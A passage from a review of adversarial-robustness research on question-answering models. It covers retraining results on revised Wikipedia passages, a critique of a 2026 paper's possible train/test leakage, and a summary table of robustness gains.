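| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 → 90.9 | 78.8 → 81.1 | 86.1 → 84.1 | 69.6 → 72.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 | 86.7 → 85.1 | 73.0 → 74.5 |

After retraining, scores on revised passages rose in ten of the twelve cases, by between one and five points. DeBERTa, the strongest model on SQuAD 1.1 before retraining, regained about a fifth of the points it had lost to the revisions on that dataset. Scores on the original passages usually fell. For DistilBERT on SQuAD 1.1, the gap between original and revised passages halved, but about three fifths of that reduction came from lower scores on the originals.

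Even these gains may be overstated. The test questions are ones that the smaller models answered correctly before a passage was revised and incorrectly afterward. Retraining of any kind changes which questions a model gets wrong, so a retrained model should get some of the revised passages right and some of the originals wrong even if it learned nothing about revisions. Retraining on ordinary data with a different random seed would measure this effect.

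Wu and colleagues put two pairs of original and revised examples in the large language models' prompts rather than retraining the models. The results were mixed. Llama-3.2-3B's drop on the SQuAD 2.0 questions shrank from 10.3% to 0.5%, but only because its score on the original passages fell from 48.42% to 43.67%. Its score on the revised passages was 43.44% both with and without the examples.

### A recent result that may involve a leak

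In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report that adversarial training nearly closed the gap between AddSent and ordinary SQuAD questions. They trained ELECTRA-base (110 million parameters) on about 80% SQuAD and 20% AddSent examples. They also added a loss that penalises the model for ranking another name, place or date in the passage above the correct one. Exact match rose from 68.90% to 89.89% on AddSent and from 85.46% to 90.73% on SQuAD.

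The number of training examples raises a doubt about these scores. In one place, the paper gives the clean part of the training mixture as 10,570 SQuAD examples. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD* lists 87,599 examples in the training set and exactly 10,570 in the validation set, also called the development set. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tested on the development set, and Jia and Liang built AddSent from 1,000 of its questions. If the clean training examples were the development set, the model had already trained on every SQuAD question it was tested on and on the unaltered version of every AddSent question.

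The mixture had 10,570 clean examples and 2,495 adversarial ones. An exact 80:20 split would need 9,980 clean examples, which makes a coincidence less likely. The higher SQuAD score is also suspicious, since Wang and Bansal's model lost about a point on ordinary questions after similar training.

Other details make it less likely that the model trained on its test questions. The paper doesn't specify which SQuAD split supplied the training examples, and elsewhere it gives 10,570 as the size of the whole mixture. A smaller ELECTRA model also fell from 78.16% to 62.85% on SQuAD after training on an 80:20 mixture, which should not happen if the mixture contained the test questions.

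Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's experiment may have a second leak, whichever SQuAD split they used. AddSent has no training set, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists a single validation split of 3,560 examples, with several versions of many questions. They trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half, and do not describe how they separated these from the test examples. If they split the examples at random, a test example from a question with four versions would have an 87.5% chance ($1-0.5^3$) of having another version in the training data. This overlap would help explain why the smaller model scored higher on AddSent (66.57%) than on ordinary SQuAD questions.

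Both leaks are only suspected, and a list of the question identifiers used for training and testing would show whether they happened. Without that list, the 89.89% is poor evidence of performance on unseen questions.

The paper's advice to use an 80:20 mixture of clean to adversarial examples is also doubtful because the mixtures it compared may have differed in size. With the smaller model, AddSent accuracy was 66.57% at 80:20, 50.90% at 70:30 and 45.62% at 50:50. But if each of the 1,779 adversarial examples appeared once, the 80:20 mixture had about 7,100 clean examples and the 50:50 mixture only 1,779. The model may have done worse because it had fewer examples to learn from, not because too many were adversarial.

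### Results by level of separation

The table below groups the main results by what was new in the test. Arrows show the change from the untuned model to the trained one unless the row lists another comparison. The measures differ, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared between rows. Results are mostly good on new facts and mixed on new datasets, and some of the clearest failures are on new types of edit.

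| What was new | Training | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | SQuAD and AddSent, 80:20, with the added loss | AddSent exact match 68.9% → 89.9%, with a suspected leak | Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh |
| Question, same document collection | Distractors and reasoned answers | HotpotQA 4.4 → 35.3, compared with training without passages | Zhang and colleagues (RAFT) |
| Fact and passage | Adversarial paraphrases | SimpleQuestions robust accuracy 6.1% → 16.9% | Yu and colleagues |
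| Fact and passage | False sentences in varied positions | Average F1 on three AddSent variants 52.6 → 76.8, compared with AddSent training | Wang and Bansal |
| Fact and passage | One true and one invented passage | Accuracy 77.0% → 98.2% | Lee, Lin and Tan |
| Fact and passage | Six kinds of number edit | True claims edited to be false: 62.8% → 97.7% | Aarnes and Setty |
| Fact and passage | Real Wikipedia revisions | DeBERTa on revised SQuAD 1.1 passages: F1 78.5 → 81.5, compared with ordinary SQuAD training | Wu and colleagues |
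| Names used in the edits | Questions with swapped names | Successful attacks 51.7% → 20.7%, compared with ordinary training | Welbl and colleagues |
| Dataset | Adversarial paraphrases | PopQA robust accuracy 3.8% → 8.1% | Yu and colleagues |
| Dataset | Hard distractors | WebQuestions 42.1% → 49.7% for the smaller model, compared with ordinary search results | Amiraz and colleagues |
| Dataset | Rewards for the answer and its source | Qwen3-30B's average on 11 benchmarks with hard distractors 41.6 → 44.4 | Lee, Jo and colleagues |
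| Dataset | Questions that fooled BERT | RoBERTa's average on 12 datasets 43.9 → 38.0, compared with ordinary questions | Kaushik and colleagues |
| Dataset | Synthetic adversarial questions | Gains on 9 of 12 datasets, compared with human-written questions alone | *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* |
| Dataset | Six kinds of number edit | AVeriTeC 95.3% → 94.2% where both models gave a readable verdict | Aarnes and Setty |
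| Type of edit | Numbers changed in claims | Pair accuracy on VitaminC, where the evidence changes: 84.3% → 54.5% | Aarnes and Setty |
| Type of edit | Other edits to sentences or questions | Changed number words: worse on sentence pairs, equal or better on BoolQ, compared with ordinary data | Joshi and He |
| Language | Six kinds of number edit, in English | Spanish true claims edited to be false: 73.7% → 97.1% of readable verdicts | Aarnes and Setty |
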